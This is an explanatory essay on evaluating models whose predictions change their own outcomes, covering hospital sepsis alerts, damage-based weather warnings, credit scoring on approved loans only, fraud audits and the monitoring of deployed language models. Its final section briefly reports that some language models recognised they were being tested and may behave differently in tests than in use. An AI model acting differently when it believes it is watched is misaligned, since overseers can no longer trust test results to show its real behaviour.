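Hiding individual alerts has another drawback. According to *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026), an experiment that randomises each decision separately overestimates the alert's benefit, because staff who see only some of the alerts tire of them less than they would in full use. Under the paper's model, the bias grows with the length of the experiment and is eventually largest for an algorithm that is right 75 per cent of the time. There is no bias for an algorithm that is always right or for one that is no better than a coin toss.

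Randomising whole wards or hospitals avoids much of this, and Balcarcel and colleagues recommend such trials. They add that a trial can take years, and the model may be out of date by then.

### Weather warnings and the damage they prevent

Weather forecasters avoid feedback only when they score forecasts against the weather itself. Many services, including the UK's Met Office, also base warnings on the damage they expect. Suppose a river would flood 100 homes, a warning covers 80 of them, and the owners save 40 with barriers. Only 40 of the 60 homes that flood were warned, so the warning seems to have covered 67 per cent of the homes at risk instead of 80 per cent, exactly as with the hospital alert. Similarly, when people evacuate a coast because of a hurricane warning, a forecast of many deaths looks exaggerated.

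If a service trained a damage model on records of past floods, the model would predict little damage in towns that prepare well. Forecasters might then stop warning those towns, and the damage would return.

Scoring the hazard separately from the damage is the best way to keep the effects of warnings from distorting a forecast's score. Warnings don't change rain or wind, though they can change river levels, because reservoir operators may release water before heavy rain. Since nobody would withhold storm warnings at random, a service has to estimate the prevented damage by comparing warned places with similar places where the warning failed or came too late. This comparison is difficult because floods differ.

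Forecasts also slightly affect the observations, because airlines route flights around predicted storms and the aircraft then take no measurements there. This matters much less than the effect of treatment on hospital data.

### Outcomes seen only for some cases

A bank finds out whether an applicant will default only if it grants the loan. Its test data therefore consist of applicants whom an earlier scorecard rated safe, and a new scorecard can look accurate on them while being inaccurate for everyone else.

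*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses rare data from Monedo, an online lender that made small loans in Spain. Monedo approved 1,967 applications at random, including ones it would normally have rejected. Of these borrowers, 66 per cent fell at least three months behind with their payments, compared with 39 per cent of the 39,579 accepted in the usual way.

When a scorecard was tested only on accepted applicants, its AUROC differed by about 0.12 from its AUROC on the random sample. The best method for training the scorecard changed the AUROC by much less, raising it from 0.798 to 0.817. Kozodoi and colleagues conclude that lenders have more to gain from better testing than from better training.

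One method of testing credit scorecards includes the rejected applicants. It assigns each of them a provisional outcome, drawn at random using the default probability from an existing scorecard, then scores accepted and rejected applicants together. It repeats this with new draws. This reduced the error in the AUROC from 0.12 to 0.011. In simulations, the method did better than ignoring rejected applicants, even when the default probabilities were badly wrong.

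The method has been tried on real data from only one lender, which approved loans automatically. The estimates become less accurate when staff overrule the scorecard for unrecorded reasons. Many rejected applications may also be missing from the data, which contain about twice as many accepted as rejected applications, although Kozodoi and colleagues put Monedo's historical acceptance rate at 20 to 40 per cent.

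Random approval gives the most reliable answer, and its cost is easy to estimate. If the 1,967 borrowers had defaulted at the usual 39 per cent, there would have been about 530 fewer bad loans. Kozodoi and colleagues assume an average loan of $375 in their profit calculation, so the extra defaults would cost the lender at most about $200,000 in principal. For mortgages the same experiment would be ruinous. Random approval can also leave borrowers with debts they cannot repay. A lender could limit the harm by approving at random only small loans to applicants just below the cutoff, but it would learn nothing about applicants further below it.

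Insurers have a similar gap because they confirm fraud only in the claims they investigate. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims, investigates the 500 with the highest fraud scores and finds 100 frauds. It then audits 200 of the other 9,500 at random and finds 4 more. That suggests the model missed about 190 frauds and catches about 34 per cent of the total. But with only 4 cases, the true figure could be from about 17 to 66 per cent. If the insurer audited 1,000 claims and found 20 frauds, the range would narrow to between 26 and 46 per cent. It would then be auditing twice as many claims as it ordinarily investigates, and most of the customers questioned would be honest people picked at random.

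### Outcomes that arrive late or change their meaning

A bank that cannot wait a year to see which borrowers default can watch an earlier sign, such as missed payments in the first three months. The relation between the early sign and the later outcome can also drift. If a government lets borrowers suspend payments during a recession, missed payments fall at once, but many defaults may only come later.

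Hospitals can use patients' health as a proxy for an alert's accuracy. Ansari and colleagues warn that this mixes the alert's accuracy with other influences. Patients may improve because of the season or a new drug, or fail to improve after an accurate alert because staff ignore it or have no effective treatment to offer.

The definitions of other outcomes are disputed. In 2016, international guidelines replaced the older checklist for sepsis with a definition based on SOFA, a score of organ function. According to *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, models trained on the older definition, including Epic's, perform erratically when researchers test them against the new one. ECMWF's upgrades similarly change the analysis used to check forecasts, but ECMWF can run both versions on the same dates.

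Even if the definition of sepsis stays fixed, a change in record-keeping can look like a change in the model. Suppose an alert flags 80 per cent of true sepsis cases and 10 per cent of patients whom the hospital has wrongly recorded as having sepsis. If 10 per cent of the recorded cases are wrong, the apparent sensitivity is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 10, or 73 per cent. If staff become less careful and 20 per cent are wrong, the apparent sensitivity falls to 66 per cent.

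A hospital can guard against this by having the same panel of doctors review a random sample of records every year, and by applying both the old and new definitions to the same patients whenever the definition changes. But the doctors' time is expensive, and they will still disagree about some cases.

### People who adapt to the model

Fraudsters look for a model's weak points, whereas the climate warms independently of the models that forecast the weather. If a bank's model flags transfers above $1,000 as suspicious, criminals who notice will send $950. The outcome is still fraud, but the input is now in the range the model associates with honest customers.

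In a milder version of this, called strategic classification, people alter their features before a model judges them. Perdomo and colleagues treat it as a special case of performative prediction, so their guarantee that retraining settles down covers it, provided that people react only mildly to small changes in the model. They tested retraining on real data but had to model how people would respond, so the experiment does not show how quickly actual applicants or criminals adapt. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) places deliberate attacks on a model in the same framework, but an attacker looks for the smallest change to the input that will have a large effect, so a mild reaction is unlikely.

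Criminals adapt to fraud-detection models, which undermines two procedures that work well for weather. A holdout of past transactions contains only the fraud that criminals committed against earlier models. Running a new model silently beside the old one keeps its predictions from affecting the outcomes, but criminals have not yet adapted to it, so its score is likely to be too good.

A bank can get better evidence by releasing the model to some customers first and auditing a random sample of the payments it approves. The number of frauds in that sample shows how fast the model is becoming less effective. Criminals can respond by moving to customers the new model does not yet cover, so the two groups do not stay comparable for long. Inputs that are hard to fake, such as years of account history, slow criminals' adaptation, but they also count against honest people with new accounts.

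### General-purpose language models

Language models combine most of these difficulties. In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, an overview by Rao, Keller and colleagues based on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It lists gaps and open questions but sets no rules. The gaps include a lack of trusted standards for monitoring, agreed baselines, and datasets with reliable correct answers. One participant complained that it is often unclear "what exactly to monitor and how".

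The first difficulty is that users change what they ask for. Suppose a model succeeds at 90 per cent of easy tasks and 50 per cent of hard ones. When 80 per cent of requests are easy, it succeeds 82 per cent of the time. If users come to trust it and half their requests become hard, its success rate falls to 70 per cent, although the model is the same. A weather service would compare its forecasts' success rate with that of a reference forecast. A developer can do much the same by running an older, frozen version on a sample of the new requests. If the older version succeeds at only 60 per cent of them, the tasks have become harder and the newer model still performs much better.

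The comparison requires someone to judge the answers, because there is no single score like the RMSE for a legal summary or advice about a quarrel. Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers often use another language model, which brings back the problem of scoring forecasts against their own model's analysis. A judge from the same developer may share the model's mistakes, and upgrading the judge can suddenly change the scores. Having every new judge grade a fixed set of answers that people have already graded would expose such jumps.

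Users' ratings are easier to collect but come from a self-selected group. One workshop participant warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when they are unhappy. Grading a random sample of conversations would avoid this bias, but it means reading private exchanges. Rao and colleagues report that participants were unsure how to reconcile monitoring with privacy.

Tests on fixed questions have a different weakness. Once published, their questions and answers can end up in web pages that later models train on. Weather archives have the same leakage, but a weather service gets new test data every day. For language models, someone has to write new questions after the training cutoff and keep them private. Scores from successive tests are then hard to compare unless the developer also runs an old model on each new test. Some models have also recognised that they were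 being tested, according to Rao and colleagues, so they may behave differently in tests than in use.

Some uses of language models do resemble weather forecasting. A developer can check whether a program passes its tests or whether a booking assistant reserved the right flight, so the developer can score a random sample every day and chart the difference from a frozen reference, much as a weather service does. A program that passes can still be wrong, because its tests may be incomplete. Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, cannot monitor their models this way, because other people run them and the developers see neither the requests nor the results.
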